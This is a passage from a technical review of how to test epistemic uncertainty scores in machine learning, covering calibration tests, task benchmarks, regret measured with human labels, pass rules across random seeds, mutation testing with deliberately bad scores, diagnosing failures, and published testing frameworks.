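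Two labels per input are enough for scores based on squared error, because k labels determine the first k moments of the distribution. Recovering the whole distribution takes more labels. For two classes, Ahdritz and colleagues prove a bound of 1/√k on the remaining error, so guaranteeing an error of 0.1 would take 100 labels per input. Their method also needs many inputs in each group. For pairs of labels, their formula gives about 1,000 inputs per group with two classes, or 8,200 with ten, to come within 0.1 of the correct distribution of pairs with 95% probability.

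Many outcomes cannot be repeated. A tester can ask several doctors to read one scan, but can observe the course of a patient's illness only once. Ahdritz and colleagues consider this limitation inherent to the problem, because a tester with one label per scan cannot separate the two groups of X-rays if the model cannot distinguish the scans.

### A calibration test for sets of predictions

Jürgens, Mortier and colleagues (2025), in *A Calibration Test for Evaluating Set-Based Epistemic Uncertainty Representations*, work with one label per input but ask a weaker question. They treat an ensemble as a set that contains every weighted average of its members' predictions. The set is valid if it contains the true label probabilities at every input. Validity implies that some weighted average is calibrated, and this is what they test:

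- A small neural network learns, on separate data, which weights to give the members at each input.
- The tester computes the calibration error of the resulting predictions on a test set.
- The tester then replaces the labels with random ones drawn from those predictions and repeats the calculation 100 times.
- If the real error is higher than 95% of the simulated ones, the test rejects the set.

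A rejection is evidence that the true probabilities lie outside the set at some inputs. It is not conclusive, because the network may not have found the best weights. In some simulations with two classes, the test rejected valid sets at a rate above its nominal rate.

Passing the test gives little information about the size of the epistemic score. An ensemble whose members all predict 0.5 for one-way coins has a disagreement score of zero, although the true probability is always 0 or 1. It passes because its average is calibrated. An ensemble also passes if one member always predicts 0 and another always predicts 1, because its set contains every possible prediction, but its disagreement score is at its maximum everywhere.

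The experiments on image classifiers show that a model can pass the test without being accurate. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet with a dropout rate of 0.5 passed with an accuracy of 51%, while the test rejected a VGG network with the same dropout rate and an accuracy of 90%. The decision also depended on the choice of calibration error. On CIFAR-100, the test rejected all six models when it used squared error but only two when it used Kullback–Leibler divergence. In all 24 comparisons, testing the plain average of the members led to the same decision as testing the learned weights.

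### Calibration and unfamiliar inputs in six algorithms

Calibration and a high uncertainty score on unfamiliar inputs can conflict, as Grefsrud and colleagues found when they checked both on the same data. They generated two datasets, A and B, of two-dimensional points whose class depended only on their distance from the origin. Most points lay within a radius of 30 in A and 20 in B. They trained six algorithms on 250 to 10,000 points from each dataset and used points at radii of 80 to 120 and 700 to 1,000 as unfamiliar inputs.

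Four of the algorithms used ReLU networks: an ordinary ensemble, a conflictual ensemble, an evidential network and Monte Carlo dropout. The other two were a Gaussian process and a Dirichlet process mixture model, which estimates how densely each class fills the input space. All six were fairly well calibrated where most of the data lay.

Far from the data, the ReLU networks usually predicted one class with near certainty and had uncertainty scores close to zero. The conflictual ensemble did this too, although it had passed nearly all the earlier checks on training set size and model size. The Gaussian process and the mixture model both had high uncertainty scores. The Gaussian process gave each class a probability of about 0.5, but the mixture model's predictions moved away from 0.5 as the training set grew, which the researchers suspect is a numerical error. With some other settings, the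 networks had higher uncertainty scores far from the data, but they had also learned the task badly.

The overconfident networks can score better on calibration in the outer part of the data. In dataset B, the generating formula gives the first class a probability of 5% at a radius of 20 and about one in nine billion at a radius of 100. The networks matched the true probabilities almost perfectly in the tail, while the Gaussian process and the mixture model were less well calibrated because their predictions were too cautious. The networks had extrapolated correctly, but they had little or no data to support their confidence.

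A further experiment removed this coincidence by giving both classes the same distribution, so the true probability was 0.5 everywhere. Far from the data, the predictions of both ensembles and the dropout network then varied greatly with the training settings and the direction from the origin. The evidential network could predict 0.5 but had an uncertainty close to zero. The Gaussian process also predicted 0.5, but its fitted output variance shrank towards zero as data were added, which removed its uncertainty everywhere. Only the mixture model gave both the right prediction and a high uncertainty far from the data. Its standard deviation was close to 0.289, that of its prior, a uniform distribution from 0 to 1.

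### What the task benchmarks reward

Task benchmarks judge a score by how useful it is. Paplhám and colleagues compare three common tasks with a fourth that measures regret, and work out which score would be best for each:

- Out-of-distribution detection: the score should separate test inputs from inputs of another source. The best score is the ratio of the two sources' input densities.
- Active learning: the best score for choosing one label is the expected fall in the retrained model's error over the whole test distribution.
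- Selective prediction: the model abstains on inputs with high scores to reduce the error on the rest. The best score is the model's expected loss, which includes noise.
- The regret task: the model abstains to reduce its regret on the remaining inputs. The best score is the regret itself.

In the reference model, an exact epistemic score can fail at these tasks. The exact variance is 0.1 at both (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the score cannot be used to detect that all the training data came from (1, 0). For active learning, suppose 99% of test inputs are at (1, 0) and 1% are at (0, 1). One more label at (1, 0) lowers the average variance by 0.009, while one at (0, 1) lowers it by 0.005, so (1, 0) is the better choice even though its score is ten times lower.

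Out-of-distribution detection benchmarks can also penalise a reasonable uncertainty score. Suppose a tester shows the letter B to a network trained on handwritten digits. Because B is not a digit, the network does better on the benchmark if it gives B a higher score than the digits. But B looks like an 8. Maximal uncertainty would mean that it could just as well be a 1 or a 7, and few functions that fit the digit data would support that, so a fairly low score is defensible. A user who wants to reject letters needs to know whether the input is a digit at all, rather than which digit it most resembles.

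For selective prediction, Paplhám and colleagues compare two photographs. People split evenly between cat and dog on the first, and the model predicts the same split, so its expected log loss is 0.69 nats and its regret is zero. Everyone agrees that the second shows a cat, but the model gives cat a probability of only 0.55, so its loss and regret are both 0.60 nats. A system that minimises loss therefore rejects the ambiguous photograph first, whereas one that minimises regret starts with the clear one.

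### Measuring regret with repeated human labels

The regret task comes from *Epistemic Reject Option Prediction* (2025), which proves that a predictor judged by its regret should decide whether to abstain based on its expected regret. To measure actual regret, Paplhám and colleagues used datasets with several human labels per image and treated the share of people who chose each class as that class's true probability. They tested fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, eight other image datasets and a collection of faces with guesses of each person's age.

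For each method, they rejected the images with the highest scores first and averaged the regret of the remaining images over all rejection rates. They scaled the result so that a perfect ordering gives 0 and a random one gives 1. The table shows where five of the fourteen methods ranked on CIFAR-10H. SWAG fits a normal distribution to weights collected late in training, and DDU scores an input by the density of its features.

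| Method | Detecting similar unfamiliar images | Active learning | Selective prediction, log loss | Regret, log loss | Regret, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| DDU | 2 | 13 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Evidential network | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 13 |
| SWAG | 11 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| SNGP | 12 | 10 | 6 | 3 | 11 |

The ranking by regret had a correlation of only 0.18 with both the ranking for similar unfamiliar images and the ranking for active learning. Two training runs of the regret task had a correlation of 0.93, so randomness in training does not explain the disagreement. With fourteen methods, a 95% interval around 0.18 extends from about −0.4 to 0.65, so a moderate relationship is possible. On the face dataset, regret had a correlation of 0.64 with detecting similar unfamiliar images and −0.08 with active learning.

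*Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* similarly found that the best formula depends on the task. Mutual information worked best for detecting unfamiliar inputs, and an epistemic score based on classification errors worked best for active learning. For selective prediction, the best score was the one that matched the task's loss.

A method can rank well in the regret task and still have high regret. The evidential network ordered its own errors best under log loss, but its regret was so high that it came last before the scaling. NatPN did much worse than random, at 1.858, and its AUROC on similar unfamiliar images was 0.256, well below chance. Its score therefore tended to order inputs backwards, which a simple direction test could reveal before anyone runs a large benchmark.

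Paplhám and colleagues compared 31 ways of choosing which examples to label in active learning, all with the same network. Under squared error, better active-learning results had a correlation of 0.98 with lower average regret in the retrained models, but only 0.47 with how well the epistemic score ranked that regret. When they chose examples by true regret, results on the image datasets were usually close to those of random selection or worse, and standard scores such as predictive entropy generally did better. A perfect estimate of regret could therefore do badly on an active-learning benchmark.

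Selective prediction agreed much more closely with the regret task. Their correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10H because the images with the highest loss were mostly those with the highest regret. On a dataset of tree photographs, training on the full range of human answers made most of the remaining loss aleatoric, and the correlation fell to 0.25.

We cannot yet tell from the human labels whether a method separates aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. For thirteen of the fourteen methods on CIFAR-10H, the aleatoric estimate ranked inputs by log-loss regret better than the epistemic estimate did. True noise and regret had a correlation of 0.87 there, so a score that tracks one also tracks the other. This supports de Jong and colleagues' argument against judging disentanglement by correlation, which the 2024 benchmark did. Any regret benchmark should include the aleatoric estimate as a baseline.

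With 50 labels per image, sampling error adds about 0.01 to the measured squared-error regret when people split evenly on the image, and almost nothing when the image is clear. This may contribute to the correlation between label noise and regret. Regret also includes errors from an unsuitable architecture or training, so even an exact posterior can do badly on the regret task.

### Faults that each evaluation detects

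The table lists five faults, with an evaluation that can detect each one and another that can miss it.

| Fault | Can detect it | Can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| The predicted probabilities are too extreme | Calibration error | Direction tests |
| All ensemble members predict 0.5 for a one-way coin | Scoring pairs of labels | Calibration error and the test for sets |
| The score has the right order but is a hundred times too small | Exact-value tests and second-order calibration | Out-of-distribution detection and the regret task |
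| The score is near zero far from the data | Direction tests and out-of-distribution detection | Calibration and pair scoring on familiar inputs |
| The score measures only how unusual an input looks | The regret task | Out-of-distribution detection |

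## Running the checks together and reading the results

No single check can identify a good score, because useless scores pass some checks. A tester needs several checks that catch different faults, a pass rule for each, and a way to trace a failure to its cause. The checks also need testing, because a correct score can fail a check built on a wrong expectation, and that failure can look just like one caused by a faulty estimator.

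### Writing down the checks

*Tailored Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Learning Systems* (Sicking, Akila and colleagues, 2022) builds each acceptance criterion from a description of the relevant inputs, a measure of quality and a threshold. A unit test also needs the conditions under which its expected result holds. An entry for the reference model could be: "The weights have independent priors and the score is a variance. After 90 more labels at (1, 0), the score at (0, 1) stays within 10% of its previous value." The entry would be wrong without the condition that the priors are independent. If the two weights had a prior correlation of 0.9, the same labels would correctly lower the score at (0, 1) from 0.271 to 0.198.

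The tester should choose the queries before looking at any scores and report results separately for queries inside and outside the training support. A pass rate of 50% over all queries could mean that the score works only near the training data.

A check that an uncertainty score falls as labels are added is uninformative at some queries. Young compared two kernels that differ only in how quickly the function varies. Far from the data, both kernels make the same prediction, so the exact score for uncertainty about which kernel is right is zero there for any number of labels and cannot fall.

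Random queries can also miss rare failures. Isaku, Sartaj and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Based Robustness Testing of Laptop Refurbishing Robotic Software*, looked for small colour changes to photographs that made screw detectors fail. For the most robust detector, 10.4% of the changes found by a guided search caused a failure, compared with 1.5% of random changes. A tester could similarly search for inputs that are far from the data but have low uncertainty scores. Any failure found this way needs confirming on newly trained networks, since it may be specific to one network.

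### Thresholds and random seeds

The threshold can change the result greatly. Isaku and colleagues also measured how much the detectors' confidence changed when their predictions stayed correct, and counted a change above 0.05 as a violation. For one detector, 17.8% of the changed images were violations. From their published counts, the rate would have been 65.1% with a threshold of 0.01 and 7.3% with 0.10. They say experts in the application should set the threshold. The tester should fix it before running the check, to avoid choosing the value that gives the preferred result.

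An exact-value test needs a margin wide enough to allow for sampling error. A variance computed from 100 draws has a relative standard error of 14%, which falls to 4.5% when the tester averages ten independent repetitions. With that averaging, a test with a 14% margin rejects a correct estimator about once in 500 runs. At (1, 0), this test catches code that returns the standard deviation instead of the variance. It misses code that uses a prior variance of 4 instead of 1, but that mistake is obvious at (0, 1).

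For a direction test, the tester can count the training seeds for which the score moves in the right direction. If the score were equally likely to rise or fall, the probability of it moving in the right direction for all ten of ten seeds would be 1/2¹⁰, or about 0.001, which is the one-sided sign-test probability. Each seed must be a separate training run. A thousand queries to one trained network count as one run because they share the same randomness from training.

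Requiring ten passes in ten runs can be too strict for a small ensemble. Suppose the members are independent draws from the exact posterior, the true variance is 1 at (0, 1) and 0.1 at (1, 0), and the check requires a higher score at (0, 1). With five members, sampling error reverses the order of the scores in 2.3% of runs. The table shows how this affects two pass rules.

| Pass rule | Random score passes | Correct five-member ensemble fails | Correct ten-member ensemble fails |
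|---|---|---|---|
| Ten of ten seeds | 0.1% | 21% | 1.0% |
| At least nine of ten seeds | 1.1% | 2.2% | 0.005% |

Published evaluations often use fewer runs or report only the best one. *probly* (2026), which presents a software library for uncertainty methods, averages its out-of-distribution detection results over three runs. Three runs would all point in a given direction by chance one time in eight. Grefsrud and colleagues trained each neural-network method 20 times and kept the run with the lowest validation loss, so their results describe a well-trained example of each method rather than the variation a user might see. Trivedi and Nord recommend checking whether results are stable across seeds, samples of data and retraining.

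Invariance tests need a different rule, because finding no significant difference in the score does not show that it stayed the same. A score that is a new random number each time has the same average before and after any change, so it could pass a test that compares only averages. The tester should also require the difference in the score within each run to be small. Using the same seed before and after the change removes some of the noise from the comparison.

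### False failures across a suite

If a correct estimator has a 5% chance of failing each of 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Setting each check's false-failure rate to 0.05/20, or 0.25%, keeps that chance at or below 5%. This method, the Bonferroni correction, also works when the checks are dependent, as they usually are when they use the same trained networks.

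A stricter standard for declaring a failure also makes real faults harder to detect, so collecting more draws is often better. Suppose all 20 checks are as difficult as the one in the table, and each passes if at least nine of ten seeds pass. A correct five-member ensemble then has a 35% chance of at least one false failure, compared with 0.1% for a correct ten-member ensemble.

Teams that run the suite every night need even lower rates. With 20 checks at the 5% level, they would average one false failure a night. *Unit Testing for MCMC and other Monte Carlo Methods* (2020) introduces tests for sampling code, with a false-failure rate that the tester can set exactly. It also introduces a sequential procedure that can reduce this rate to 1 in 100,000 while still detecting most faults. At that rate, 20 nightly checks would produce one false failure about every 14 years.

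### Testing the suite with bad scores

A tester can find out what a suite can detect by running it on scores that are wrong by design. The table shows the results for five such scores in the reference model: a constant, a random number, the squared length of the input, 1/(1 + n) and the entropy of the prediction. The entropy is ½ ln(2πe(σ² + v)), where v is the exact variance and σ² is the noise variance. A score passes if it gives the expected result in at least nine of ten runs, and "unchanged" means within 10%. The tests start with nine labels at (1, 0) and a noise variance of 1. When the noise changes, it changes for the query label too.

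| Check | Exact variance | Constant | Random number | a² + b² | 1/(1 + n) | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score is 0.1 at (1, 0) and 1 at (0, 1) | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Moving from (0, 1) to (0, 2) multiplies the score by 4 | pass | fail | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Score is higher at (0, 1) than at (1, 0) | pass | fail | fail | fail | fail | pass |
| 90 more labels at (1, 0) lower the score there | pass | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
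| 90 more labels at (1, 0) leave (0, 1) unchanged | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | pass |
| Rotating the data and query together leaves the score unchanged | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass | pass |
| 36 labels with noise variance 4 leave (1, 0) unchanged | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail | fail |
| Naive: 90 more labels at (1, 0) lower the score at both inputs | **fail** | fail | fail | fail | pass | fail |
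| Naive: moving from (1, 0) to (0, 0) raises the score | **fail** | fail | fail | fail | fail | fail |
| Naive: rotating only the query by 90° leaves the score unchanged | **fail** | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |
| Naive: 9 labels with noise variance 4 leave (1, 0) unchanged | **fail** | pass | fail | pass | pass | fail |

The exact variance passes all seven sound checks and fails all four naive ones. The squared length passes the scaling check but does not respond to new data. The score 1/(1 + n) responds to new data but not to scaling, and it passes three of the four naive checks. Across all 11 checks, the exact variance passes seven and the squared length passes six. A tester should therefore remove the naive checks rather than rely on the sound ones to outweigh them.

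Entropy is the hardest of the bad scores to detect. When the noise is fixed, it rises and falls with the exact variance, so it passes every check in the table that tests only direction or invariance, except where the noise changes. The exact-value check alone rejects all five bad scores. If no exact value is available, the comparison of (0, 1) with (1, 0) and the noise check with 36 labels are together enough to reject all five in this example.

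The joint rotation check rejects only the random number here, but it can catch other faults, such as code that ignores the second coordinate and so returns 0.1 before a 90° rotation and 0 after it. Trying the checks on deliberately bad scores is what software engineers call mutation testing, in which they plant faults in a program to see which ones the tests detect. Testers who find a new fault in a real estimator can add a simplified version of it to the collection of bad scores.

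### Diagnosing a failure

*Testing MCMC code* (2014) distinguishes unit tests, which check small pieces of code, from integration tests, which check whether the parts work together. Checks on hand-made distributions test only the formula, while checks on a trained estimator are closer to integration tests. The formula checks should come first, because a mistake in the formula can make every later check fail.

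Sicking and colleagues treat a neural network as a single unit because its parts interact too strongly to test separately. But a tester can often replace one part of an uncertainty estimator and keep the rest. For a regression network, the tester could freeze the internal features, fit an exact Bayesian linear regression to them and repeat the failed check. If the check now passes, the original posterior approximation is the likely cause of the failure. If it still fails, the tester should examine the features and the prior.

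| Pattern | Suspect first | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made distributions give wrong values | Formula | Work out one small case by hand |
| The score is too low but rises as members are added | Formula, because it has too few draws | Add members until the score settles |
| The score is wrong near plentiful data, even with the right prior and many draws | Posterior approximation | Compare with an exact posterior on a small problem |
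| The score does not fall when relevant labels arrive | Posterior approximation | Duplicate every training row and retrain |
| Irrelevant labels lower the score far from the data | Posterior approximation or features | Fit an exact regression to the same features |
| The score is right near the data but wrong by a constant factor elsewhere | Prior, including the starting weights | Change the prior or starting scale |
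| The input moves but its features do not | Features | Find the layer where the change disappears |
| An exact posterior fails the same check | Test | Derive the expected result again |

One symptom can have several causes, so the patterns are only a starting point. If uncertainty does not generally fall as data are added, Grefsrud and colleagues suggest looking for a misspecified model, an approximation that dominates the result, or an implementation error.

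An ordinary ensemble can have two faults at once. In the reference model, raising the starting scale corrects the ensemble's variance at (0, 1), so the fault there is in the implied prior. The variance at (1, 0) remains 0 after this change, so that fault is in the posterior approximation.

Small ensembles can fail even when every member is a correct draw from the posterior. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) points out that mutual information computed from a few independent draws is too low on average. For a coin whose probability of heads is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the exact score is 0.368 nats, but two draws give an average of 0.184 and five give 0.300.

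The paper corrects for this with the jackknife, which recalculates the score with each member left out in turn and uses the results to estimate the bias. For two members, the correction doubles the score. The average is then exactly right, but a pair that disagrees gets 0.736, which is above the two-class maximum of 0.693. The correction therefore works better for averages over many ensembles than for the score of one small ensemble.

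Mutual information also cannot exceed ln M for an ensemble of M equally weighted members. With five members and a hundred classes, the ceiling is 1.61, whereas the maximum for an unlimited ensemble is 4.61. *Position* argues that such limits help explain why disagreement is poor at detecting unfamiliar inputs. If the score levels off as an input moves away from the data, the tester should compare it with this ceiling before attributing the plateau to the network.

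A score near zero far from the data can result from how the model extrapolates, which is part of its implied prior, even when the variance calculation is correct. In the experiments of Grefsrud and colleagues, the standard deviation was roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability, so it fell to zero wherever the ReLU networks predicted 0 or 1. Grefsrud and colleagues compare this behaviour to a prior with all its probability at 0 and 1. Under that prior, a single positive label gives a prediction of 1 and a variance of 0, while a uniform prior gives a prediction of 2/3 and a variance of 0.056. However, they warn against relying on this interpretation, because the networks were not designed with such a prior.

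A poor detection result can also come from a benchmark that doesn't suit epistemic uncertainty. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) shows that epistemic uncertainty can become less useful for detecting unfamiliar inputs as the training set grows, because the posterior over the model's parameters narrows. The epistemic score may then correctly fall on unfamiliar inputs too. In that case, a lower detection result would be a reason to add a separate detector rather than to raise the epistemic score.

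### Tuning a method until it passes

A developer who sees the results can remove a failure without fixing its cause. Suppose a suite checks only that doubling the input (a, b) multiplies the score by four and that labels at (1, 0) lower the score there. The squared length a² + b² passes the first check, and 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of labels, passes the second. Their product, (a² + b²)/(1 + n), passes both. With nine labels, it gives the correct score of 0.1 at (1, 0), but it also gives 0.1 at (0, 1), where the correct score is 1.

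Repeated attempts can produce a pass by chance. A random score has a 1.1% chance of passing a direction test in at least nine of ten seeds. If a developer tries 50 independent versions and keeps the best, the chance that at least one passes rises to 42%. The developer should record how many versions they tried and test the chosen one again with new seeds.

New seeds do not help if the method was designed around the check. The conflictual ensemble passed nearly all the checks on training-set size and model size, but its scores were still close to zero far from the data. Grefsrud and colleagues also replaced the ReLU units with tanh units, whose outputs are bounded. This sometimes raised uncertainty on unfamiliar inputs without reducing accuracy, but not consistently across datasets or training-set sizes. A developer who had tested only one dataset could have mistaken tanh units for a general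 solution.

Sicking and colleagues suggest hiding some or all of the test cases from the development team, as machine-learning competitions do with private test data. For a suite of unit tests, the hidden cases should include different kinds of change as well as new inputs. In the reference model, a tester could publish the checks at (1, 0) and keep those at (0, 1) private. Once a developer has used a hidden case to choose between methods, it is no longer hidden, so the tester needs a new one.

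### Published testing frameworks

Published frameworks cover much of this procedure, but most of them do not include tests of epistemic scores with known answers. The assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, which Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues (2023) describe in *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, is for developers and auditors. For uncertainty estimates, it requires developers to:

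- choose at least one metric and set target intervals for it
- test on data that they did not use for training or calibration
- document any adjustments they make during testing
- document any criteria that the system does not meet

These rules make it harder to tune a method without anyone noticing. However, the suggested metrics are likelihood, the Brier score and calibration error, which depend only on the combined prediction. If a team used only these metrics, an ensemble with well-calibrated predictions whose members never disagreed could meet every target. The catalogue's section on uncertainty explains how to carry out an assessment but doesn't report results from one.

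Sicking and colleagues organise tests into four levels. Technical tests check basics such as invalid outputs and random seeds, and global tests check average quality on familiar and unfamiliar data. The third level examines subsets and individual inputs, and the fourth adds other checks, such as whether uncertainty is equally reliable for different groups of people. They recommend running the simple tests first to find serious faults early. To reach an overall verdict, a team can require every test to pass or argue why some failures are acceptable. The paper does not apply this conceptual framework to a working system.

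Trivedi and Nord give a table of 13 diagnostics in four groups: formal validity, empirical reliability, agreement with the structure of the problem, and usefulness for decisions. Some resemble the unit tests here, such as checking confidence on unfamiliar inputs and checking whether uncertainty respects known symmetries. They describe the table as illustrative rather than a fixed protocol. It lists quantities to measure and possible tools but no pass thresholds, and their position paper reports no experiments.

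Grefsrud and colleagues came closest to running a small suite of checks. They tested the same six algorithms for calibration, response to more data and response to distance. As the training set grew, average uncertainty on the test set fell or stayed level for five algorithms but rose for the evidential network. They judged such trends from plots and averages, without numerical pass thresholds, and caution against generalising beyond their three synthetic datasets.
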